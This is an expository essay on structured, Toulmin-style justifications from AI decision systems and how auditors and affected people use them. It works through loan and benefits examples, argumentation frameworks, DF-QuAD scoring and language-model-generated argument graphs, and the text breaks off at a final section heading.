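# Structured justifications from AI decision systems and their role in auditing

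## What a structured justification is and what auditing requires of it

A structured justification gives the reasons for a decision in labelled parts: a claim, the facts behind it, the rule that connects the two, and the objections that could defeat it. Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make or recommend decisions about people, and some of these systems can produce reasons in this form. An auditor may check the reasons for faults, and a person harmed by the decision may use them to challenge it.

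A refused loan shows how such reasons differ from other accounts of the same decision. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented applicant with a monthly income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The bank's model estimates a 0.8 probability that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a cut-off, say 0.6. If the bank sends her only her estimate, she learns that she was refused and how far she was above the cut-off.

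The bank could instead send a list of influential factors. SHAP, a common technique for producing such a list, splits a model's output for a single case into a contribution from each input. The average score across all applicants is 0.4; her income adds 0.2, her defaults add 0.3 and her stable job subtracts 0.1, giving her a score of 0.8. She can now see what moved the score, but not why an income of 900 euros should count for 0.2 or whether anything could outweigh the defaults.

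Tajouri and colleagues also write the refusal as a rule that applicants with an income under 1,000 euros and more than one recent default are refused. They imagine an applicant who replies that a short illness caused her defaults and that she has paid on time since. If the bank's credit policy contained both the rule and an exception for cases like hers, the refusal would fit the six-part layout that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958.

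| Part | Its role | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion that needs defending | The bank should refuse this application. |
| Data | The facts under the claim | The applicant earns 900 euros a month and has defaulted twice in the past year. |
| Warrant | The general rule that licenses the step from data to claim | The bank refuses applicants who earn under 1,000 euros a month and have more than one recent default. |
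| Backing | The support for the warrant | The bank's own records show that most such borrowers fail to repay. |
| Qualifier | The strength of the step | The refusal is presumptive, because the rule holds for most applicants of this kind and not for all. |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that set the warrant aside | The refusal falls if a short illness caused the defaults and the applicant has paid on time since. |

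Toulmin was arguing against the idea that formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, covers all good reasoning. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through his standard example. Harry was born in Bermuda; people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects; so Harry is presumably a British subject, unless, for instance, both his parents were aliens. Toulmin insisted that the birthplace and the parents' status do different work. The birthplace creates a presumption by itself, while the fact that the parents were not aliens only removes one possible exception. In the same way the two defaults support a refusal on their own, and the absence of an illness merely clears an objection out of the way. A bank that never asked about illness still has a case, but a case with an unanswered objection in it. (Software can compute whether a claim survives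 once someone establishes the rebuttal.)

Backing varies more than the other parts. Verheij reports that Toulmin compared three similar-looking warrants, one backed by zoological classification, one by nationality statutes and one by statistics about religious belief. The backing for lending rules varies in the same way. An auditor reviewing a 1,000-euro threshold needs the repayment figures or the text of the regulation, depending on which the threshold is based on. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which analyses what a record of a decision must preserve, replaces backing with the decision-maker's authority, so the question becomes who had the power to adopt the rule.

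The builders of medical expert systems, programs that advised doctors by applying rules taken from specialists, were troubled by the gap between a rule and its backing. MYCIN, a 1970s system for infectious diseases, let users type WHY or HOW and replied with an English version of the rules it was using, as described in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004). This was a real advance, though users struggled to get a coherent argument out of a long chain of rules. In the spring of 1979, William Swartout watched medical students and fellows use another program, which advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. One of them asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. The program could not explain, so Swartout answered that surgery was coming up, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting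 Programs*, Swartout (1981) wrote that the programmer had used medical knowledge to write the code but had not included that knowledge in it. The program could give advice without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His remedy was a system that wrote the advisory program itself from stored medical facts and principles, and kept a record of how it had done so.

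### Explanation, justification and trust

The factor list and the six-part layout differ in kind as well as in length. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable under some rule or norm. If the bank tells the applicant that her income is too low to cover the instalments safely, she may understand this and still ask who chose the threshold. Tajouri and colleagues count the bank's statement as an explanation, and would look for a justification in the credit policy and the purposes behind it.

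Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, compares explanations of AI decisions to a judge's written reasons. Readers expect a judgment to give the facts of the case, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's brain activity or stray thoughts. Górski thinks a refused borrower should get the same kind of explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the judge who signs the reasons normally also made the decision, whereas an AI system may have one component that scores the applicant and another, such as a language model, that writes the reasons afterwards.

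Some papers use the word "justification" more broadly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), it concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, across the whole population of applicants. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026), it means the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. A bank with a lawful, well-tested model could have an excellent justification in either sense and still have no good reason for refusing a particular applicant.

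Accounts also differ on what makes a justification succeed. Tajouri and colleagues tie success to the recipient's reasoned acceptance, and deny that a justification must always appeal to an outside norm. They acknowledge that a misleading justification could succeed by this standard. For example, a company that rejects job applicants from poorer districts might say that it prefers to hire locally and support the community, which sounds decent but hides the real motive.

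Trust, which is a person's attitude to a system, has to stay separate from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, predicted from a review of earlier studies that explanations in Toulmin's form would be more persuasive and would lead to greater trust, agreement and acceptance. Experimenters had already studied in 1995 how different kinds of explanation affect auditors. But the prediction is about attitudes, and a well-laid-out false reason might raise trust as much as a true one without making the system more trustworthy.

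### What an auditor does, and what a challenger does

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can reconstruct a decision and test it against evidence and rules. Brandes describes much the same property in terms of the written record. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, judge how far to rely on it, derive it again and challenge it. Brandes works out what the record must contain by removing one item, such as the rule or the evidence, and checking which of these four uses is no longer possible.

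Reconstruction requires the data and the warrant. The auditor applies the rule to an income of 900 euros and two defaults, and checks that a refusal follows. If somebody had to judge whether an illness excused the defaults, the derivation stops at that point. Brandes wants this stated plainly in the record so that no reader mistakes a judgement for a computation.

To test a decision against rules, an auditor examines the warrant and its backing, checking whether the policy was in force on the day, whether the repayment figures support a threshold of 1,000 euros, and whether the law allows that threshold. An auditor with only the factor list can do little of this, since a contribution of 0.2 is not a rule that anyone adopted.

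An auditor also needs the warrant to compare cases, applying it to other applicants' data. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) discusses the common intuition that closely similar applicants should receive the same decision. This intuition has legitimate exceptions. For example, a lender may accept an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical applicant of 17, who lacks legal capacity. An auditor cannot distinguish such a cutoff from a fault using scores alone, but the warrant states the cutoff. Two applicants with two defaults each, one on 990 euros and the other on 1,010, fall on different sides of the cutoff in the warrant. If two applicants receive different decisions, nothing in the policy separates them and the intuition applies, then at least one of the decisions is wrong, although the comparison does not show which.

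The applicant herself has a narrower aim, which is to contest the decision. Contestation is a challenge to a decision, on stated grounds, that can lead the decision-maker to change it. Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to reverse the decision, such as earning another 100 euros a month. Offering recourse treats the refusal as correct, while a person who contests it assumes it was wrong.

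She needs a ground first, and the parts of the layout are places to look for one. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should move a decision-maker by its own standards, and each bears on a different part:

- Wrong information undermines the data. A public record may belong to someone else with the same name, and a corrected credit file would prove it.
- Neglected evidence can establish the rebuttal. Here that means a hospital letter and a run of payments on time.
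- Disagreement among equally good models weakens the qualifier. Suppose the bank's developers could with equal reason have chosen any of a hundred models, of which 70 refuse this applicant and 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 of them err; if approval is correct, 70 do. Either way, a model picked at random from the hundred has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her, provided that her data are accurate.

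Factor lists give an applicant weaker grounds for contesting a refusal. A list might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the list approximates the model closely enough, such a conflict with a sound intuition establishes only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near the applicant. The refusal itself may still be correct. But the list can help her catch a factual error. If it shows "defaults: 2" and she has had only one, she can object at once without needing the other five parts.

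Then she has to get the decision changed. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the outcome, and they base their definition of contestability on the lower standard. The hospital letter alone might get her a review, but she would probably need the payment history as well to get the loan. Toulmin's layout doesn't help with procedure because it has no slot for who decided, how long the outcome stands or where a challenge should go. Brandes adds all of these to the record. The layout also doesn't guarantee her a hearing, which depends on her legal rights. The bank has some incentive to keep challenges down, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) includes the warning that a decision-maker can in theory shape an explanation to make people less likely to contest.

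### Four questions about stated reasons

Evidence on structured justifications has to show whether the reasons are faithful and complete, whether people use them well, and whether the decision was right.

A justification is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the decision. Brandes, who calls this fidelity, explains that nobody can establish it from the justification alone, because any procedure that reads only the justification must return the same answer for a true one and a false one of the same form. The auditor has to check it against the documents it cites or against a second record made by someone the decision-maker does not control.

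A justification is complete if it states every ground that the governing rules require. Software can check only part of this, so a person also has to read the answers. For example, a record format that Brandes designed earlier accepts an entry whose claim, rule and route of challenge are all blank. A stricter check catches the blanks but still passes an uninformative phrase such as "route to the responsible reviewer".

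A reviewer who uses a justification well shows calibrated reliance, following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An applicant who uses it well spots real grounds for a challenge if there are any, and doesn't waste months on a hopeless one.

Whether the decision was right depends on the standard used to judge it. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that matches the truth about whether the applicant would have repaid from one that matches what her features warrant, given the risk the lender has chosen to accept. If the model's estimates are accurate, one in five applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.8 would repay. Refusing all of these applicants fits the evidence but is mistaken about the fifth of them who would have repaid. One can also object to the lender's rule itself, which is a separate complaint.

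The loan example shows that these questions can have different answers. Suppose the scoring model refused the applicant because of her postcode, and a language model then wrote the justification in the table. The justification is complete because it gives every ground the policy requires. But it is also a post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that its reasons were written after the decision and did not produce it. The refusal might still be right, since under the policy her income and defaults would have led to the same result.

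Or suppose that the model did apply the policy's rule, and the bank reports this truthfully but leaves out the illness exception, which the policy requires it to state. The reasons are then faithful but incomplete, and an applicant with a hospital letter never finds out that it matters. Reasons can also be faithful and complete but used badly, for example if the bank states the exception and she sends the letter, but a loan officer confirms the refusal without reading it.

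Finally, the two defaults in the credit file may belong to someone else with the same name. The justification accurately describes the system's reliance on the file and includes everything the policy requires, but the decision is wrong. A reviewer who checks the stated defaults against the applicant's own bank statements can discover the mistake and approve the loan.

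## Whether a decision should be judged by its stated reasons

In the postcode example, the bank's model refused the applicant because of where she lives, and the bank sent her reasons that fit its credit policy but had nothing to do with her score. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that this mismatch matters less than it seems. They think anyone who wants to hold the bank to account should ask whether there are good reasons for the refusal, and can mostly ignore how the model works.

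### The case for looking at reasons

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. A normative reason counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anyone. In the paper's example, John fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor instead and put nobody at risk.

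They then argue that the usual explanation tools can't supply a motivating reason. SHAP, which produced the factor list in the loan case, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one applicant, both approximate the model after it has produced a decision. LIME's formula for one refused applicant would differ from its formula for another, because each fits the model only around that applicant. The applicant expects to learn what led to the model's decision but gets an approximation. The approximation doesn't give her a normative reason either, since nothing in the fitting procedure reliably tracks what is fair.

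Babic and colleagues think a person can trust a model without knowing what led to its decision. Patients have relied on paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the agencies that approve drugs. Understanding a model also doesn't guarantee trust in it. A simple, transparent formula for allocating donor organs could weigh all the proper factors but cut a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this formula would trust it less.

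Babic and colleagues want challenges to automated decisions to work like appeals in court. An appeal judge in the American federal courts usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors. She decides whether the reasons in the opinion are sound, without investigating whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. Similarly, Babic and colleagues think a patient placed low in an organ queue is entitled to a morally persuasive account of his place, including his need, his likely benefit and the factors, such as race, that should never count. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

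That conclusion depends heavily on reliability. Paracetamol was shown to be reliable in trials, which compare outcomes across many patients. A doctor's excellent reasons for prescribing it to one patient would not have been enough to show this. Even in this favorable example, then, trust without understanding depends on evidence from many cases.

### What makes the reasons good

Much of this literature builds on Henin and Le Métayer, whose article *Beyond explainability* appeared in 2022. They hold that a justification must appeal to an outside norm, such as a law or an ethical principle. According to Brandes's summary, they argue that explainability isn't enough to make a decision system legitimate, and that justifiability and contestability are the key requirements.

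These two requirements support each other, because an applicant can contest a stated norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with an invented exchange. A bank refuses a borrower because his debt-to-income ratio is over 45 per cent, the ceiling in its credit policy, which it bases on consumer-credit law. He replies that a new permanent job has raised his income. The bank answers that the ceiling protects borrowers from taking on too much debt and that it must hold everyone to the same standard. He may well lose, but he and the bank are at least arguing about the ceiling and when to allow exceptions to it.

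Henin and Le Métayer also designed Algocate, an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea but consider the tool hard to use in practice, because somebody has to specify every decision norm in logic and rank the strength of the arguments. (Some researchers nevertheless think that contestable AI needs software that can argue and revise its own decisions.)

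Tajouri and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the ideal of an impartial discussion that the best argument wins. They also borrow from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman the idea that people argue to win the agreement of a particular audience, so no argument binds everyone by itself. They distinguish four kinds of justification, which appeal to technical soundness, legal or moral norms, values the recipient shares, or an open exchange of arguments.

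They apply this to French university admissions, where a national platform called Parcoursup has matched school-leavers to courses since 2018. Its designers defend it as technically better than its predecessor and fully lawful. Rejected candidates mostly don't dispute that it is lawful. They believe a good student has earned a place, and they want to make that case to a person. But a programme manager may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and candidates usually receive standard replies. The justification fails even if everything in it is true, because it appeals to a norm the candidates weren't asking about.

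In a position paper, Kolářová and Schmude offer three arguments, not empirical findings, in favor of justifications. First, justifications meet a need for information, because people treat a decision system as if it acted on purpose and so want to know why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Second, justifications influence whether people accept or contest a decision, and how. Third, justifications encourage accountability throughout a system's life, because designers who expect to defend their goals in public have to think about them early. Their sample justification concerns a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. It lists points for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone.

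Babic and colleagues warn that people's acceptance of a decision can be a problem, because a justification can serve as an "opiate for the masses" that placates people and suppresses criticism. Kolářová and Schmude doubt that individual challenges can resolve systemic faults, so they would leave the main responsibility for checking decisions with governing institutions.

### A good reason for a decision made on a bad one

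A bank that refuses people by postcode can search each file for the most respectable reason, such as the applicant's income or defaults, and give that in the rejection letter. Someone who reviews only the stated reasons will find nothing wrong, and the bank will continue to refuse people by postcode.

The red sports car example raises the same problem for the people who devised it. People lose trust in that formula because they can read it. Suppose the hospital kept the formula secret and a clerk wrote to each low-ranked patient about his age and chances of surviving surgery. Every letter might be persuasive, and nobody would find out about the car's role in the formula. Late records add to the problem because, as Brandes points out, a reader cannot tell an accurate one from a rationalisation. For related reasons, American courts reviewing public agencies are wary of explanations given late.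 Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described coworkers who adjusted the content of accountability records or falsified them.

One of the defenders' replies is that human motives are no easier to discern. A judge's real motives may be hidden even from the judge, and appeal courts review decisions without knowing them. But Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This is a significant concession, because a bribed judge can still write an impeccable opinion and reach the correct result. If the bribe still matters, then either motives matter in themselves, or they give readers reason to doubt the parts of the opinion they can't check. Both points also apply to the postcode.

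They also argue that even a false justification is a check on power, because it forces the decision-maker to commit to something that others can attack. This is true, but a commitment is more useful when someone can compare the next decision with it. One letter to one applicant gives little basis for that comparison.

The best reply is that the stated reasons can produce the decision if a person makes it. Babic and colleagues quote Parfit and Broome's remark that when we act for a normative reason, "it becomes our motivating reason". Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a second program argues for refusal from the applicant's income and defaults, and a loan officer checks the figures and refuses on that ground. If the decision is hers and the model only prompted it, the stated reasons did produce it. This holds only if the officer would reject a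 weak case for refusal, which has to be tested by experiment. The model must also flag the right files. If it flags only applicants from poor postcodes, the postcode determines whom she considers refusing, even if she has sound reasons for every refusal.

What influenced a model's decision also matters for predicting its later ones. Babic and colleagues suggest that we ask about people's motives to decide whether to trust them in future, and that this makes little sense for machines, which have no readily discernible motivations. But a model's dependence on postcodes can carry over to the next applicant even if the model has no motives. Someone who only wants to know whether she should have got this loan can often ignore that dependence, but an auditor who wants to know how the bank will treat the next thousand applicants has to look beyond the letters for tests of the model.

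### True reasons and selective rules

Stated reasons can also mislead when all of them are true. Suppose a benefits office has a rule that applications without proof of address fail. Last year, 100 applicants from the north of the city and 100 from the south sent no proof.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without proof of address | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 90 | 30 |
| Approved anyway | 10 | 70 |

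The office writes to each of the 120 refused applicants, citing the rule and the missing document. An applicant who checks her letter will find that the rule was in force and that she didn't send the proof, and an auditor who reads all 120 letters will find nothing false. Sorting the letters by district doesn't show whether the office treated the districts differently. Northerners received 90 letters and others received 30, but that might only mean that three times as many northerners forgot the document.

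The evidence is in the files of the 80 people whom the office approved without proof. They received no refusal letter and have no reason to complain. The auditor must compare their files with those of the refused applicants to see that, among people with the same gap in their papers, the office refused 90 per cent of northerners and 30 per cent of southerners. That difference is more than eight times the standard error for groups of this size, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

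The letters might even pass a test of faithfulness, since each refused applicant might have been approved if she had sent the proof. But a refused northerner can't learn from her letter that the office usually approved southerners who didn't send it either. Asking around may not help. Among applicants who sent no proof, the office approved about one in ten northerners and seven in ten southerners, so if she knows mostly people from her own district, she will probably conclude that the office is strict with everybody.

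Auditing a case is therefore different from auditing a system. A case auditor checks the facts in one file, the rule, and any objection to applying it. Auditing a system means checking how the rule operates across many files, which requires the approvals as well as the refusals, the same facts about each applicant, and a record of each applicant's group. A system audit can expose a fault that isn't visible in any single refusal, but comparing the groups doesn't reveal the cause. The southerners might have sent a substitute document that the office accepts, in which case the letters left out an exception that northerners could have used. Or the clerks might have been more lenient with southerners. The figures also don't determine whether the office should now approve the 90 or refuse the 70.

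Babic and colleagues have an answer to this objection, because they don't confine justification to single cases. They imagine 100 patients queuing for organs. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 are Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is 57th. They find it hard to see how his place could be justified, unless perhaps the hospital had ordered the queue at random, and they leave open whether the process or the distribution should count for more. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so an auditor who saw this queue should doubt that the draw was fair. On their account, the benefits office lacks a justification for its pattern of refusals, even if its letters are good.

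A defender can fairly add that the auditor found the fault without examining the model's inner workings, using only the documents, the decisions and the applicants' districts. Selective application is therefore a reason to compare cases, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone needs an account of how the model works. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends evaluating outcomes, arguing that what people want from explanations is difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. But an auditor of outcomes still needs the stated rule, as in the loan case, to know which applicants to compare.

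An auditor deciding what to do about a pattern in a system's decisions needs to consider the system's inner workings. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. The justification therefore depends on what causes the disparity. The hospital could end up with roughly equal numbers by switching halfway through to treating the poorest patients, but it would still owe people an explanation for changing the rule.

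Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks governments to justify the system instead of its individual decisions. She separates five things that a government might justify: the outcome in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how well its training achieved this, and its effects on society. Existing methods concentrate on the outcome and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to answer to the public for the other three, by standards that citizens settle politically. Her opening example is "Catch and Revoke", a State Department policy from March 2025 that uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. Officials first cited a 1952 immigration statute, and later only a criminal-records check. A full and accurate letter to every student would have been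 an improvement, but the public still would not have learned why the department chose this tool or whom its errors affect.

Pamuk is right that letters can't do this, but reasons in individual cases still matter. Even a lending system with fair aims and effects can refuse an applicant because someone with the same name defaulted, and she needs her own letter to catch the mistake.

### Who should referee a challenge

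Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, describes contestation as an argument with an idealised sequence. A person learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, and considers whether a challenge is worthwhile. She then argues for a change, the system may answer with a justification, and finally someone adjudicates. If a bank refuses her a loan because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, she can dispute the figure, or accept it and argue that a fair-lending norm should override the bank's policy.

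Diakopoulos holds that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee such arguments. In his sequence the system argues for one side, so if it also gave the verdict, it would be judging its own case. The dispute is also partly about norms, and Babic and colleagues argue that the facts developers can train a model on don't determine which ethical principle should prevail. A model might learn what most people believe, but majorities have been badly wrong, as they were wherever they supported slavery. Babic and colleagues therefore want humans to write the justifications too, at least for now. Other defenders of justifiability would let a second model write them, which is compatible with Diakopoulos's position as long as the verdict comes from somewhere else.

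Human review isn't enough if the referee sees only the challenger's file. A northerner who appeals her refusal will be told, correctly, that her proof of address is missing. Diakopoulos cites Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's view that an operator who handles challenges needs access to the reasons for the output and the authority to act on them. In the benefits office, the operator would also need the southerners' files, to check whether any of them were approved without proof of address.

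A challenger needs power to get that far, and the idealised sequence assumes they have it. Diakopoulos draws on a study by Pi and colleagues of dozens of real disputes, in which operators denied responsibility, withheld information, blamed human staff or stalled. He sees more promise in groups, such as unions and public-interest organisations, which can pool information and sustain pressure for longer. He also suggests designing systems so that people can find others in the same position. A group with members in both districts could make the comparison that no single applicant can, but it would need the approved applicants to come forward or the office to share its files.

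## How argument-based systems compute and revise decisions

An argument-based system starts from the reasons for and against a decision, computes the outcome from them, and computes it again if someone adds an objection. By contrast, a bank that composes its reasons after refusing an application can pick reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. Researchers have studied argument-based systems for more than thirty years, in a field called computational argumentation. For most of that time people had to write the arguments by hand, but language models have recently begun to write them.

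### Which arguments survive

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) formalizes the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Its framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. It leaves out the contents of each argument, including the facts and the warrant from Toulmin's layout, so only the attacks matter.

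His example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war, about whose government is blocking negotiations.

- **Accusation.** The first speaker blames the other's government, because it doesn't recognise his.
- **Retort.** The second speaker answers that the first speaker's government doesn't recognise hers either.
- **Terrorism charge.** The first speaker replies that hers is a terrorist government, which would excuse his own for not recognising it.

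The accusation and the retort attack each other. The terrorism charge attacks the retort, and nothing attacks the terrorism charge.

Dung's most cautious method accepts arguments in rounds. The first round accepts every argument that has no attackers, which here means the terrorism charge. Each later round adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already accepted. The second round adds the accusation, because its only attacker is the retort and the terrorism charge attacks the retort. A third round adds nothing, so the final set contains the accusation and the terrorism charge but not the retort. Dung calls this set the grounded extension.

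A less cautious method looks for sets of arguments that defend their own members. A set is admissible if its members don't attack one another and if, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the full quarrel, this method gives the same answer as the cautious one. If the quarrel had ended with the retort, there would be two preferred extensions, one containing only the accusation and the other only the retort, because the two arguments attack each other. The grounded extension would be empty.

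The same kind of tie could easily come up in a loan file. Suppose an applicant's payslip shows 1,300 euros a month, her tax record shows 900, and each document casts doubt on the other. The cautious method accepts neither, so the bank needs a default. If its default is to refuse, the applicant carries the burden of proof. An auditor has to look for the method and the default in the bank's policy, because neither appears in the graph.

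None of this tests whether an argument is true. The terrorism charge survives because the second speaker doesn't answer it, and a bank's false statement about an applicant would also survive if she was never shown it and so couldn't dispute it.

### Arguments with scores

Some reasons for a loan decision usually carry more weight than others, which Dung's framework can't express. A quantitative argument graph adds support links and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its supporters and attackers are taken into account. The software then computes a final strength for each argument, starting with those that have no supporters or attackers and moving on to the arguments they support or attack.

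Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, designed DF-QuAD, a widely used formula for calculating an option's strength from the arguments for and against it. An earlier formula switched to a plain average as soon as an option had both supporters and attackers, so even a weak objection could sharply lower the option's strength. In their example, engineers are choosing how to control the ventilation in a dining room. Leaving it to the occupants had a strength of 0.95 until someone objected that careless users could cause losses. The objection cut the strength to 0.675 under the earlier formula and to 0.85 under DF-QuAD.

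Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, set out the calculation in two steps. The first pools all the attackers of an argument into one number, *a*, and all its supporters into another, *s*. For attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ,

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and *a* is 0 if there are no attackers. The formula for *s* is the same, so two supporters of 0.5 pool to 0.75. The second step applies the difference to the base score, *b*:

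- if s is greater than a, strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a);
- otherwise, strength = b − b(a − s).

An argument's score moves a fifth of the way from its base score towards 1 if its supporters' combined strength exceeds its attackers' by 0.2, and a fifth of the way towards 0 if the attackers' is greater by the same amount. When every base score is 1 and the graph has no support links or loops, the arguments in Dung's grounded extension get a final score of 1 and all the others get 0, so his cautious method is a special case of this one.

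Suppose a bank gives the claim "refuse this application" a base score of 0.5 and refuses if the final strength is above 0.5. The applicant's low income supports refusal with a score of 0.8, and a documented raise attacks refusal with a score of 0.6. The applicant then shows that the income figure dates from before the raise. This adds a new argument, with a strength of 0.5, that attacks the low-income argument.

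| Argument | Before she objects | After she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (base score 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Documented raise (base score 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refuse (base score 0.5) | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |

An auditor can check this by hand and work out how close the case was. The objection needed a strength above 0.25 to reverse the decision. At 0.2, it would have cut the low-income argument to 0.64 and the claim to 0.52, and the bank would still have refused her.

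The claim's base score matters just as much. If the bank had started "refuse" at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the claim's score would have gone from 0.76 to 0.56, and the same objection would have failed. A high base score therefore puts the burden of proof on the applicant, much like the default for ties in Dung's framework. A bank could set the base score to 0.7 without changing the reasons it sends her.

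### Letting a language model write the arguments

Somebody has to supply the arguments and the scores. In systems such as those of the Dutch police, specialists do much of this work by hand. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave the job to a language model, and tested the method on deciding whether a claim is true or false. It has three stages:

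1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
2. In a separate prompt, the model estimates how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 per cent. These estimates become the base scores. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate.
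3. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system labels the claim true if it finishes above 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues ran this on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, drawn from tests of common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical knowledge. They compared it with asking the model directly and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are some of the accuracies for the shallower version:

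| Model and claims | Asked directly | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The last column is close to the first two, and with 500 claims a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably and adds a faithful explanation. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

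The gap between the two graph columns is more worrying. Accuracy is clearly lower when the claim starts at 0.5, where the arguments alone determine the answer, than when it starts at the model's own estimate. The shallower version did better with the model's estimate in 21 of the 22 pairings of a model with a set of claims. But that estimate is just the model's opinion of the claim, given as a number without reasons. In one example, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the argument for has a score of 0.85, the argument against has 0.70, and the claim finishes at 0.75. The formula implies that the claim started at about 0.71, so the arguments moved it by only 0.04. The graph records the calculation accurately, but most of the final score came from the model's unexplained estimate.

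### What an objection is guaranteed to do

A user can contest the output by changing a score or adding an argument. In one case, a model gave a score of 0.9 to a fallacious argument against a true claim. When a user lowered the score to 0.5, the claim's label changed from false to true.

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD such changes never move the result in the wrong direction. An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and counts against the claim if the number is odd. The applicant's point about the stale figure attacks an argument that supports refusal. That path contains one attack, so strengthening her point can't make refusal stronger.

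A successful objection to the income figure might not weaken refusal either. Suppose the applicant also has two defaults, and the bank treats these as a reason for refusal with a strength of 1. The pooled support is then 1 whatever happens to the low-income argument, so "Refuse" stays at 0.7 after her objection succeeds.

Freedman and colleagues note that another formula, the quadratic energy model, meets a stricter standard, under which such an objection always moves the result at least slightly. The model adds strengths up instead of pooling them, and it shrinks small differences. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. In the original loan case, without the defaults, the model gives "refuse" a strength of 0.519 before the objection and 0.501 after it, so the bank still refuses the loan. DF-QuAD led to approval with the same facts,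 scores and cut-off. An auditor therefore needs to know who chose the formula and why, just as with the 1,000-euro threshold in a credit policy.

The guarantees also apply to false objections. A forged payslip moves the result in the same direction as a real one, so the outcome depends on the strength the system assigns to the objection. The applicant gets the loan if a language model scores her objection at 0.5, but not if it scores it at 0.2.

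### Working back from the result

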